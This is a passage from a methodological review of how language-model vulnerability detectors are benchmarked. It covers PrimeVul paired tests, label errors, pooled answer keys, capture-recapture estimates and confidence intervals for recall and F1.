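Flagging every function in PrimeVul's test data would give an F1 of 0.05. StarCoder2's accuracy and F1 in the middle column imply that it found about 12 of the 695 flaws. Vulnerable functions make up 2.7% of PrimeVul's test data and about 4.5% of BigVul's, but by the conversion formula, that difference alone would leave StarCoder2's F1 above 0.5. PrimeVul also has cleaner labels, no duplicates and newer test code. Ding and colleagues did not change these one at a time, so the table doesn't show how much each defect had inflated the BigVul scores.

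The order of the models also changed. StarCoder2 was first on BigVul but last when trained and tested on PrimeVul. However, the PrimeVul scores are close, and UniXcoder leads StarCoder2 because it found roughly 111 flaws instead of 85, with about the same precision.

### Misses at a fixed false alarm rate

Ding and colleagues argue that F1 doesn't show how many false alarms a tool raises. They propose tightening a detector's cutoff until it flags at most 0.5% of safe functions, then reporting the share of flaws it misses. In the invented test set, this limit would allow four false alarms. CodeBERT had an F1 of 0.63 on BigVul, but at this limit it missed 82% of the flaws. StarCoder2 had the highest F1 on BigVul but ranked third by the share of flaws missed. On PrimeVul, the five models missed between 89% and 92% of the flaws.

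The score does not depend on prevalence, but it requires a detector that gives each function a number instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The 0.5% limit is also a choice, and it is lenient for real code. If one function in 500 were vulnerable, the best of the five models would raise about 22 false alarms for each flaw it found.

### The paired test

PrimeVul also includes pairs made up of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, which share at least 80% of their text. The model judges each version separately. It may get both right, flag both as vulnerable, flag neither, or get both wrong, which Ding and colleagues call a reversed pair. A model that relies on a project's coding style or on the function's general purpose will tend to give both versions the same answer.

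GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, classified both functions correctly in 12.9% of 564 pairs. Random guessing scored 22.7% in the same table, close to the 25% expected from coin flips. Ding and colleagues therefore concluded that GPT-4 could not beat chance.

That comparison was unfair to GPT-4. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, point out that a program that flags a share q of functions at random gets q(1 − q) of pairs right. This is 25% for a coin flip but only 9% for a program that flags nine functions in ten. A model that gives similar functions the same answer scores lower still. A program that ignores the repair should, however, reverse as many pairs as it gets right, whatever its flag rate. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract one from the other:

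Net score = share of pairs right − share of pairs reversed

GPT-4 got about 73 pairs right and reversed 47, for a net score of 4.6 points. This is a weak result, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

The net score equals recall minus the false alarm rate, a measure the OWASP Benchmark already uses. Recall is the share of pairs right plus the share with both versions flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share reversed plus the share with both flagged, so the share with both flagged cancels out. On a set made only of pairs, accuracy always ranks models in the same order as the net score, but F1 may not. Across seven models and six paired test sets, Cichoń and Dmitruk found that F1 correlated strongly with how often a model flagged both versions (a rank correlation of 0.86) and hardly at all with how many pairs it got right (0.16).

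GPT-4's result is now old, but scores on PrimeVul's pairs remain low. The first four rows below come from Cichoń and Dmitruk, who used 200 of the pairs. The other rows are for the 435 test pairs in a later version of the data.

| Model and method | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% |
| Grok 4.3 | 18% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, read by a trained classifier | 22% |
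| GPT-4o in an automatically designed harness | 24% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash in the VulTriage harness | 26% |

The GPT-4o result is from *MetaVul* (2026), and both GLM results are from Lbath and Amini. *MiST* (2026) describes models that reached 19% to 21% after training on security text and then on PrimeVul itself. The exception is *Security Is Relative* (2026), in which several agents write down how the code should behave before judging it. Cichoń and Dmitruk give its score as 64%.

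Qwen3-8B, a small open model, also reverses many more pairs than Claude Opus 4.8, so this table does not show that it is better at security. On a larger set of 1,000 pairs, Qwen3-8B got 21% right and reversed 11%, while Opus got 18% right and reversed 2%.

Models with low scores may still be able to tell the two versions apart. Damie and colleagues found that leading models chose the repaired version about 87% of the time when shown both together. That test may have been too easy, since the repaired version was longer in 87.5% of Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs. But other experiments by Damie and colleagues also suggest that a model's internal activity contains information that its verdict leaves out. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of 67 models and checked which version of a pair it scored as more vulnerable. On pairs of nearly equal length, it was typically right 78%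 of the time, while the written verdicts of the six models they compared were at or slightly above chance. The classifier mostly recognised code that repairs add, and did little better than chance when the repair had removed code.

### Scores on code from elsewhere

A high score on one collection is more convincing if the model also scores high on an independent one. Li and colleagues built BenchVul for this purpose. It has 50 vulnerable functions for each of 25 dangerous types of flaw, and their repaired versions. Language models generated examples where real ones were scarce. Reviewers checked 275 pairs and judged that 92% contained a genuine flaw that a reader can understand from the function alone. This suggests careful selection can avoid much of the problem Risse and colleagues found.

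Li and colleagues report accuracy, and guessing would score 0.50. When UniXcoder was trained on BigVul, it scored 0.776 on BigVul's own test data and 0.519 on BenchVul. When it was trained on CVEfixes, its accuracy fell from 0.713 on CVEfixes' test data to 0.607 on BenchVul. When it was trained on TitanVul, a collection that Li and colleagues had filtered using language models, its accuracy rose from 0.584 on TitanVul's test data to 0.767 on BenchVul.

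The researchers attribute the rise to TitanVul's quality, but BenchVul may also be an easier test, and it came from the same seven sources as TitanVul through a similar filter. Adding generated examples to the training data raised accuracy to 0.874, but the same generator had produced part of BenchVul, so the model may have learned to recognise the generator's style.

In *Guessing As A Service*, Panebianco, Isgrò and colleagues tested PDBERT, a model trained to detect flaws, on 31,326 functions from BigVul. It had a precision of 0.91, a recall of 0.43 and an F1 of 0.58. They then gave it 12 snippets, most of them very short, including four vulnerable functions paired with their fixes. PDBERT classified all 12 as safe, even a vulnerable one that makes the textbook mistake of copying a user's input into a 256-byte buffer without checking its length.

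Six of the 12 snippets were vulnerable. A detector with a recall of 0.43 would miss all six about 3% of the time, so the result is probably not bad luck. But the snippets look very different from BigVul's functions. One would not compile because it tries to move an array, which C does not allow. Another, labelled safe, can print memory beyond the end of its buffer. Panebianco and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is limited. The result supports their suspicion that PDBERT learned patterns peculiar to BigVul, but it cannot show how often the model fails on real code.

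### When bad labels leave the ranking intact

A company might reply that it only claims to have compared two models, and that wrong labels hurt both equally. It might add that an artificial test can be useful because it isolates one skill, as PrimeVul does by pairing functions that differ in little besides the repair.

The argument about equal harm is correct under one condition, that a model's verdicts do not depend on whether a label is wrong. Suppose a share e of the vulnerable labels and a share g of the safe labels are wrong. Then

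Measured (recall − false alarm rate) = (1 − e − g) × true (recall − false alarm rate)

Every model's score shrinks by the same factor, and the ranking survives as long as e + g is below 1.

F1 has no such protection. Suppose 25 of the 50 functions labelled vulnerable in the invented test set are actually ordinary safe functions. Detector A flags 60% of real flaws and 7.4% of safe functions. The cautious detector from the first section flags 30% and 1.1%, and has the same F1 as detector A when all the labels are right.

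| | Detector A | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|
| F1 with the wrong labels | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| F1 after correcting them | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Recall minus false alarm rate, wrong labels | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Recall minus false alarm rate, corrected | 0.53 | 0.29 |

Detector A wins on F1 only because of the bad labels, even though they were distributed at random.

The condition often fails too. A model trained on repair commits can learn what functions in such commits tend to look like, so it gets credit for matching the wrong labels as well as the right ones. Copies of test functions in the training data help the model that memorises best. Language models that were not fine-tuned on a collection may still have seen it in pretraining data taken from the internet, and some will have seen more of it than others.

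Li and colleagues trained the same six models on each of several collections, then scored them on that collection's own test data and on BenchVul. As a rough test, the last column shows how well the two rankings agree, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

| Collection | Vulnerable labels judged right | Agreement between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25% | −0.54 |
| CVEfixes | 52% | 0.32 |
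| DiverseVul | 60% | 0.60 |
| CleanVul | 91% | 0.94 |

The three best models on BigVul were the three worst on BenchVul, while CleanVul's ranking hardly changed. The exact figures mean little, because there were only six models and five of the BigVul-trained ones scored within two points of each other on BenchVul. Bad labels also damaged the training here, which would not happen to a model that is only prompted. Still, the trend is what one would expect if rankings became less reliable as labels got worse.

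Cichoń and Dmitruk compared how six sets of pairs ranked seven models that had not been trained on the test collections. The rankings agreed moderately, and much more than they would by chance, although some of the sets share data. But only three of 36 comparisons between models next to each other in a ranking showed a difference larger than the margin of error. Such collections can separate strong detectors from weak ones, but they can rarely separate two that score nearly the same.

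### Reading a data section

A paper should describe its data in enough detail for a reader to check the following points. A company can publish these details even if its self-built test set is private.

- Who checked a sample of the labels, how many they checked and what they counted as vulnerable. If 86% of 50 labels are right, the true share could be anywhere from about 74% to 93%. The sample should include safe functions.
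- Whether the safe functions are repaired versions or unrelated code. Repaired versions are a harder test, while unrelated code leaves more room for shortcuts such as word counts.
- Whether the authors removed copies after ignoring spacing, and whether they also compared the test with other collections used for training.
- Whether the test functions are newer than the training data. For a language model, the relevant date is when its training data ends.
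- How a trivial classifier scores on the same data. Anyone who can train a detector can also run a word-count test.
- For pairs, how many the model reversed as well as how many it got right.
- Whether anyone confirmed the flaws by running the code. Cichoń and Dmitruk's collection includes 1,541 pairs whose flaws researchers had reproduced, which is much stronger evidence than a commit message.

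## Checking tests in which models search whole codebases

In a search test, the builder can score a model's reports only against a list of known flaws. The result depends on which code the builder chose, who compiled the list, how reports are matched to it, and what happens to a correct report that matches nothing on the list.

### Which code and which flaws

Sinanan-Singh (2026), in *In Security, a Missed Bug Beats a False Alarm Every Time*, describes a test by Appen, a company that labels data for AI developers. Appen gave 21 models the code of 41 web applications with 141 known flaws. On average the models found 87% of the hard-coded secrets, such as passwords written into the source code, but only 29% of the authorisation bypasses and 18% of the flaws in session management. The same models would therefore score almost five times as high on a test of secrets as on a test of session flaws.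 The mix of flaws in a test can also favour particular models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each found 88% of the flaws in how applications store sensitive data, while several others found between 38% and 56%.

The mix of flaw types depends partly on who found the flaws. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri warn that bug bounties, penetration tests and a company's own engineers each tend to find certain types, so the mix in their Airbnb list reflects all three sources.

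A builder can avoid that problem by planting flaws, and then also knows exactly how many were planted. Microsoft reports that its scanning system MDASH found all 21 flaws planted in a private test driver, with no false alarms. On five years of confirmed cases in two Windows components, it found 96% in one and 100% in the other. But a company that builds both the detector and the test may plant the kinds of flaw it designed the detector to find, and it may have tuned the detector on its own past cases.

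### When a report counts as a find

Under Appen's matching rule, a model's report must name the right family of flaw and the right file, plus the right endpoint and function where the answer list gives them. The rule uses families because the standard catalogue of flaw types, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), has overlapping entries, so two experts can correctly file the same template injection flaw under different CWE numbers. Requiring the exact number would change a model's F1 by up to 12 percentage points, more than the seven points that separated GLM-5.2 from Claude Code in Semgrep's June headline.

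*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) did require the exact number in one of its tests, which used single functions. It lists confusion between two neighbouring authorisation types among the models' "universal blind spots". Some of those models may have detected the flaw but given it the neighbouring type's number.

The rule also has to define what counts as one flaw. Suppose three endpoints call the same helper function, and the helper fails to check who owns a record. One test builder might list this as one flaw and another might list it as three. A model that reports the helper once would get full credit on the first list, but on the second it might get credit for only one of the three flaws, or for none if the rule requires the endpoint's name.

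Some builders let a language model judge whether a report matches. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri did so, and they describe two checks as open problems: comparing the judge's decisions with people's, and testing whether it is equally strict with models that write up their findings differently. Builders who do this should at least publish how often people agreed with the judge on a sample.

### Real flaws that are missing from the list

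Pooled labels are an answer key made by reviewing what earlier tools or models reported, so they omit flaws that all of those tools and models missed. In *LLM Code Reviews*, for example, people reconciled several models' reviews of 18 pieces of work into an answer key of 154 confirmed issues.

The method comes from document retrieval. In the TREC evaluations, which NIST has run since 1992, there were too many documents for assessors to read them all for every query. They read only the documents that the competing systems had ranked highest, and the scoring treated the rest as irrelevant. This was reasonably fair to the systems that had contributed documents to the pool. A later system that worked differently could retrieve relevant documents that no assessor had read, and lose points for each one. Researchers can test for this bias by removing from the pool the documents that only one system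 contributed, then scoring that system again. If its score falls sharply, the pool is unfair to systems that did not contribute to it.

The same thing happens with code. Suppose a codebase has 80 flaws, and a pooled list includes 50 of them. An older model helped produce the list, and a newer one did not.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that match the list | 30 | 30 |
| Real flaws missing from the list | 0 | 20 |
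| False alarms | 10 | 10 |
| Precision, pooled list | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Recall, pooled list | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| F1, pooled list | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Precision, complete list | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Recall, complete list | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| F1, complete list | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The newer model does everything the older one does and finds 20 more real flaws. On the pooled list, those 20 flaws reduce its precision by a third and make it lose the lead.

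Experts, not models, made Appen's list. Two examined each application independently and a third settled the result. Sinanan-Singh acknowledges that a report outside the list may still be a real flaw that the experts missed, and Appen is now testing the models' reports by attacking the applications. The outcome could change the ranking considerably. None of the five models with the highest recall is in the top five by macro F1, and Mistral Medium 3.5, which made 586 reports, is last on macro F1. Nobody will know how many of those reports are false alarms until Appen finishes.

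*DeepsecBench* (Ubl and Dodds, 2026), a test from the web hosting company Vercel, takes a different approach. It has 231 known findings, and a judge model rules on every report outside that list. Each accepted report raises precision, but recall still counts only the 231. The test combines precision and recall into an F2 score, which favours recall. Under these rules, the newer model in the example would score 0.636 and the older one 0.625, so finding 20 extra real flaws would put the newer model about 0.01 ahead.

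depthfirst's *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026) tries to find places where the list is probably complete. depthfirst, a security company, measures precision only in files where developers have already fixed a known flaw, and ignores reports about other files. The project must have at least 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and nine months must have passed without another reported flaw in the file. The reasoning is that attackers and bounty hunters crowd around a known flaw, so they would probably have found any others.

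depthfirst supports this with an estimate of the chance that such a file still hides another flaw:

Chance = 1 − (1 − π) / S

Here π is the share of files that had another flaw at the start, and S is the share of those in which nobody has reported one since. With π set at 10%, the chance falls below 2% after about 500 days without a report in popular projects. The chance falls over time whatever π is, so depthfirst says the value of π doesn't matter, but it does affect how high the chance is. If π were 20%, the same data would give a chance of about 13%.

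The better evidence comes from the first few runs, in which depthfirst's researchers read every report outside the list. Correcting the list changed precision by less than 5%, and further rounds yielded no new real flaws.

Snyk, which sells a code scanner, used that scanner's own reports as the answer list for a test of language models. The scanner therefore scores 100% automatically, and the best model configuration scored 75.4%. Snyk's name for the score, "Snyk-reference F1", is fair because it measures agreement with the scanner. A model that reported a real flaw the scanner had missed would lose points.

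### Estimating what nobody found

A study by the security company Echo shows how incomplete a pooled list can be. Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 in the same harness on three widely used open-source libraries. The models made 446 reports, according to IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), which carries Echo's press release. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Echo then removed repeats, unreachable issues, documented behaviour and false positives. That left 121 distinct issues, of which 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

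The three models made 143 finds in total, counting a shared find once for each model that made it (100 + 2 × 20 + 3 × 1), and 100 of them were not shared with any other model. If the answer list had come from two of the models, about 70% of the third model's finds would on average have counted as false alarms, even if every one was real.

Agreement between models was not a reliable sign of a real flaw either. All three models had reported the same eight issues, and Echo's filter removed seven of them.

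Not all of the 121 issues are confirmed flaws. Smith (2026), in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*, reports that Echo tried to exploit the 55 that a model had rated High or Critical. The exploits failed for 13 of these and did much less damage than claimed for another 11. GLM-5.3 wrote the exploits, although it was one of the models under test and, by Echo's own account, the worst of the three at judging what was exploitable. Some of the 13 may therefore be real flaws that GLM-5.3 failed to exploit.

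Overlap can also give an estimate of how many issues all three models missed. Ecologists call the method capture-recapture. To count the fish in a lake, they mark a first catch of n₁ fish, release them, and see how many marked fish, m, turn up in a second catch of n₂. If the marked fish have mixed evenly with the rest, the lake holds about n₁n₂/m fish, so a smaller overlap implies a larger population.

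Suppose each of three models has the same chance p of reporting any given issue, independently of the others. Then the share of all issues reported by exactly one model is 3p(1 − p)², and the share reported by exactly two is 3p²(1 − p). The second share divided by the first is p/(1 − p). In Echo's data this ratio is 20/100, so p is 1/6. The share reported by no model is (1 − p)³, or 58%, which implies a total of 288 issues, 167 of them unreported. The same assumptions predict 1.3 issues reported by all three models, and Echo observed one.

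Despite that good fit, the figure of 167 is fragile:

- **False alarms inflate it.** A mistake that only one model makes looks just like a rare fish. If 40 of the 100 single-finder issues were false, the estimate would fall from 167 to 60.
- **Models are not independent.** If some flaws are easy for every model, the overlap is larger than chance would produce and the estimate is too low. If each model specialises in different flaws, the estimate is too high.
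- **Matching errors count twice.** If Echo failed to notice that two models had described the same flaw, one shared issue became two unshared ones.
- **Some flaws may be out of reach.** The calculation assumes that every flaw has some chance of being found. It can't count flaws that none of these models would ever report.

Echo's data also cannot separate differences between models from differences between runs, because each model ran only once per project. In Snyk's test, nearly half of the vulnerability reports that came only from language models appeared in just one of five identical scans. A second run of Mythos might have added many new issues too. This matters because Echo advises using several models, as its own product does.

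Some evidence suggests that the models searched differently. Smith describes a flaw, found only by Mythos, that lets 512 bytes of input crash a service. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it while looking for another kind of attack. SRLabs, a security research company, also found little overlap. Only two of 53 categories of flaw were caught by all four models it tested. But SRLabs had not validated the categories, and one model examined only one of the two codebases, which limited the possible overlap.

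### Five test sets from 2026

GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest score in DeepsecBench, with a precision of 96%. On a test described in AWS's *The state of AI for security*, it flagged 92.5% of safe code when given a plain prompt, which works out to a precision of about 52%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest recall (62.4%) of the 21 models in Appen's test, but found only 5.6% of the flaws in DeepsecBench, fewer than GLM-5.2. The test builders' choices explain much of these differences.

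| Test set | Size | Who decided the answers | Main score | Builder's own system ranked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception Benchmark, AWS | 9,695 scored samples, about half vulnerable | Several independent reviewers, with people settling hard cases | False alarm rate and share of flaws missed | Yes, Amazon Nova 2 Lite |
| DeepsecBench, Ubl and Dodds | 231 findings in 50 files | People | F2 | No, but every run uses Vercel's gateway |
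| dfbench, depthfirst | 910 flaws in 253 examples | Public disclosures, reviewed by its researchers | Recall, with precision on 27 examples | Yes, dfs-large1 |
| Appen's set, Sinanan-Singh | 141 flaws in 41 applications | Three experts | Recall | No |
| Web applications, Dahiya and colleagues | 118 flaws in five applications | The researchers | Share of flaws found | Yes, its own agents and models |

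CWE-bench, from Collinear AI, is not in the table because it tests whether agents can fix flaws, not find them. An agent that repairs only part of a flaw gets no credit. In one task, three of four leading agents blocked the publicly documented routes to a flaw but missed a new route.

AWS's test is a labelling test, included here because its results are easy to confuse with those of a search. Each model gets one attempt at each sample, without tools. AWS generated the samples, tried them on leading models, and discarded those that a model got right easily. This favours models that were not used in the filtering, since the remaining samples are ones that the other models did not easily get right. AWS does not name those models in its announcement. The safe samples are also decoys, so the false alarm rate on them is a poor guide to the rate on ordinary code.

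If reviewers disagree about a sample, AWS leaves it out of the score instead of changing its label, which keeps out wrong labels. People who checked 100 scored samples found no errors, although up to about 3% could still be wrong. Leaving out disputed samples also removes the ambiguous cases that a security team deals with every day. AWS's own model gained no visible advantage from this. With the plain prompt, it was 56.3% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing.

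DeepsecBench favours exhaustive searching. Sorting its 25 results by recall alone gives the same order as sorting by F2, although precision ranges from 29% to 96%. If Claude Opus 5 at its medium setting had raised no false alarms, its score would have risen only from 28.4 to 29.1. Opus 4.8 probably scored poorly partly because it did less work. At the highest setting its run cost $7.56, against $127.93 for Opus 5. All 231 findings come from one secret codebase, so a model that happens to suit that codebase has an advantage that outsiders can't detect.

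dfbench draws on many projects, and most of its examples contain several flaws, so it rewards models that keep looking after the first find. depthfirst observed that stronger models had higher recall partly because they reported more, and that many of the extra reports were not worth a security team's time. The recall ranking does not penalise this. Unless otherwise stated, depthfirst ran the models in its own harness, which may suit its own model best.

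Appen also puts recall first, arguing that a missed flaw can lead to a breach while a false alarm wastes an hour. Its test applications come from a public collection, and their code contains some hints, such as revealing variable names and comments. This favours models that use these hints or saw the applications in training.

Dahiya and colleagues had their agents attack five running web applications without access to the source code. This favours systems with a fixed routine for trying each type of attack, and Dahiya and colleagues built one. Claude Code found 17 of the 118 flaws by itself, 36 with standard security tools, and 83 with their routine added. Their abstract gives the first two results as 4–8% and 10–19%, but the counts come to 14% and 31%. The upper figures in the abstract match only two of the five applications.

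They developed both the routine and the applications, and trained their own models partly on examples generated from those applications. The count of 83 comes from Claude, so their training did not affect it, but any result from their own models on these applications is suspect.

In their separate test on 150 functions, their own Defense model ranks first, with an F1 of 0.873 against 0.774 for Claude Opus 4.7. The counts show that these are macro F1 scores. On vulnerable-class F1, the lead shrinks from ten points to six (0.874 against 0.811).

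### Tests made from a rival's finds

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected organisations, and publicised some of the flaws the model had found. Others soon tested whether cheaper models could find the same flaws. Such a test favours the model whose finds make up the answer list. Suppose a codebase has 100 flaws and two equally good models each find a random 30 of them. If the first model's 30 finds become the answer list, the first model scores 100%. The second model is expected to score 30%, and so is the first model if it searches again.

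*Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog *I've done some things*, scores models on nine flaws that Mythos had found. Other models can at best equal Mythos on this list, because it contains nothing that Mythos missed. But the blogger kept a flaw only if Claude Opus 4.7 could understand it when pointed straight at it. This removed any flaw too subtle for Opus, which makes Mythos look less exceptional.

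The models knew which file to examine but not what to look for, and each had one run per flaw. GPT-5.5 found four of the nine flaws, as did Google's small Gemma 4, which got extra attempts because of crashes. GPT-5.5 Pro topped the original ranking with 50% because it found two of the four flaws it tried before its $100 budget ran out. The blogger says the results prove nothing. The comparison with Mythos is also uneven, because Mythos's publicised finds came from a large search effort. Epoch AI, a research group, likewise says of Mythos's record in general that earlier models might have found the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on looking.

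The security company AISLE made the task much easier. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, describes giving eight small or cheap models only the function that contained a flaw, often with a hint. All eight spotted a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that lets an attacker send more data than a buffer can hold. The other flaw, in OpenBSD, depends on how a comparison fails when two numbers are very far apart. Only GPT-OSS-120b explained it in full, while Qwen3 32B described the code as robust.

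At first, AISLE's FreeBSD test contained only the flawed function, so a model that flags everything would have passed. A reader then pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a flaw after the function had been repaired. AISLE ran six of the models three times on each version. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original, but also reported one in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. Across the six models, recall was 1.00, the false alarm rate was 0.67 and F1 was 0.75, compared with an F1 of 0.67 for flagging everything.

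AISLE also tried more than 25 models on a short piece of Java that looks vulnerable but discards the user's input before it can do harm. GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek R1 got this right, while many larger models did not. Fort describes this as close to "inverse scaling", meaning smaller models do better. One snippet is too little evidence for that, and the pattern has exceptions. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were right in all three of their attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 was also right.

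Fort acknowledges that the experiments do not show that open models can find and exploit such flaws unaided, and that the results are an upper limit on what the models would achieve in a full search. He claims that much of the reasoning is widely available once something has isolated the right function. But he also concludes that "discovery-grade" capability is broadly accessible. That is a stronger claim, because isolating the function is a large part of discovery.

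Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports how well five models found flaws when they had to search the whole file. Each model had eight attempts at each flaw. The table shows how many times the model named the right function, either as its main finding or anywhere in its answer.

| Model | OpenBSD, main finding | OpenBSD, anywhere | FreeBSD, main finding | FreeBSD, anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
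| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

In its summary, Semgrep says that no model found either flaw. This is correct under its strictest matching rule, which also requires a full explanation of the flaw. Under the loosest rule, Qwen found the OpenBSD flaw every time and Opus found the FreeBSD flaw in seven of eight attempts. When Semgrep showed the models only the relevant function, Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini recognised the FreeBSD flaw in all eight attempts, which agrees with AISLE's result.

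The whole-file test was not a full replication of Anthropic's work either. According to Fort, Anthropic's harness let Mythos form hypotheses, run the software and watch for crashes, whereas Semgrep used a single simple prompt. A different harness may be enough to change Opus 4.6's result. *Public Models Reproduce Key Anthropic Mythos Vulns*, a summary of another experiment, reports that Opus found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts when an agent divided the files into sections and searched each in turn.

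AISLE later published its own search pipeline and reported that the small model GPT-5.4-nano had used it to find the FreeBSD flaw for under $100. *System Over Model, Tested* describes an outsider's attempt to repeat this on about 50 files with two models that anyone can download, GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma 4 31B. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first. A second run found it, but the pipeline also passed along so many false alarms that the real flaw was hard to pick out.

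## Testing whether the gap between two models is real

A model can miss a flaw in one run and find it in the next, so its score depends partly on luck. It also depends on which flaws happen to be in the test set, since a different 50 from the same kind of code would have given a different recall. The tester also chooses a prompt, an effort setting, a cutoff and a harness, and any of these can help one model more than another. Statistical methods can account for both kinds of luck, but not for settings that favor one model.

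### An interval for recall

A 95% confidence interval gives a plausible range for the true value behind a score. The method that produces it should capture the true value in 95% of repeated tests. For recall, the Wilson interval is a good choice. If r is the measured recall, n is the number of vulnerable items and z = 1.96, its two ends are

(r + z²/(2n) ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

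Suppose a model finds 20 of 144 flaws, a recall of 13.9%. The interval has a midpoint of 14.8% and a margin of 5.7 points on each side, so it runs from 9.2% to 20.5%.

Only vulnerable items count towards n for recall. Detector A's recall of 60% was measured on 50 flaws and has an interval of 46% to 72%. Its false alarm rate of 7.4% was measured on 950 safe functions and has an interval of 5.9% to 9.2%. Adding 9,000 safe functions would narrow only the false alarm interval. With 200 flaws, a recall of 60% would have an interval of 53% to 67%, so halving the width takes about four times as many flaws.

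Many testers use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution, r ± 1.96√(r(1 − r)/n). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for tests with many questions. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) objects that specialised tests often have only tens or hundreds. In its simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The simpler formula is also unreliable when r is at or near 0% or 100%. For example, Microsoft's MDASH found all 21 flaws planted in a test driver, for which the formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval is 85% to 100%.

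### An interval for F1

F1 is not an average over items, so neither formula applies to it. *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Precision, Recall and F-Score, with Implication for Evaluation* (Goutte and Gaussier, 2005) treats precision as the unknown probability that a report is right, and recall as the unknown probability that a flaw is caught. It starts from a prior that favours neither high nor low values, then uses the observed counts to calculate how likely each possible value is.

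Bowyer and colleagues recommend a similar method that handles all four outcomes together:

1. Add 1 to each of the four counts. For Detector A this gives 31 true positives, 71 false positives, 21 false negatives and 881 true negatives.
2. Draw several thousand sets of four probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution with those numbers. This distribution generates shares that add up to 1.
3. Calculate F1 from each set.
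4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results.

Detector A's F1 of 0.40 has an interval of about 0.30 to 0.50, and Detector B's 0.31 has one of about 0.18 to 0.46. The number of true negatives again makes no difference. The `credible` software package, which implements Goutte and Gaussier's model, can also calculate the probability that one system's F1 is higher than another's. With a flat prior, and treating the two results as coming from separate tests, the probability that A's F1 is higher than B's is about 83%. A nine-point lead on 50 flaws is therefore suggestive, but not strong evidence.

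### Flaws from the same project

Both methods assume that the items are independent, but flaws in the same project often resemble each other. Suppose the 50 flaws come from ten projects with five flaws each, and Detector A finds every flaw in six projects and none in the other four. Its recall is still 60%, but the 50 results amount to only ten independent ones, and the Wilson interval for six out of ten is 31% to 83%.

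A bootstrap that resamples whole projects can allow for this:

1. Draw projects at random from the test set, as many as it contains. Put each one back after drawing it, so that some projects appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate both models' F1 on all the items in the chosen projects, and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the middle 95% of the differences. If that range includes zero, the test has not established which model is better.

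Miller shows how much the grouping can matter. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large after allowing for the grouping. The size of the effect depends on how similar the items are. If each group has m items and the correlation between two items in the same group is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) estimated the correlation ρ at 0.74 for variants of the same maths problem but only 0.037 for software repair tasks from the same repository. With 20 tasks per repository, even that small correlation increases the standard deviation by about 30%.

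The bootstrap is unreliable when there are few projects. In Qiu's experiments, intervals from resampling whole groups should have contained the true score 95% of the time, but did so 85% of the time with ten maths templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one. The five web applications that Dahiya and colleagues used are probably too few, and the method can't be applied to DeepsecBench because it has only one codebase.

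Qiu proposes estimating ρ from other models' earlier results and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the factor above. This worked well for simple success rates but much less well for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage fell as low as 76%. It may not work for F1, which is not a simple average either.

Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for F1 are too narrow on small tests even when the items are independent. Their own method avoids that problem but doesn't account for items from the same project being related. A cautious tester can calculate both intervals and report the wider one.

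### Flaws that only one model found

When two models search for the same flaws, comparing their separate confidence intervals wastes information. McNemar's test uses only the flaws that one model found and the other missed, because flaws that both found or both missed don't show which model is better at finding them. If the models are equally good, each flaw that only one of them found is equally likely to have been found by either.

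Suppose Detector D finds 22 of the 50 flaws in the invented test set and Detector A finds 30. They could both find many of the same flaws or only a few.

| | Large overlap | Small overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 20 | 12 |
| Found only by A | 10 | 18 |
| Found only by D | 2 | 10 |
| Found by neither | 18 | 10 |
| p-value | 0.039 | 0.18 |

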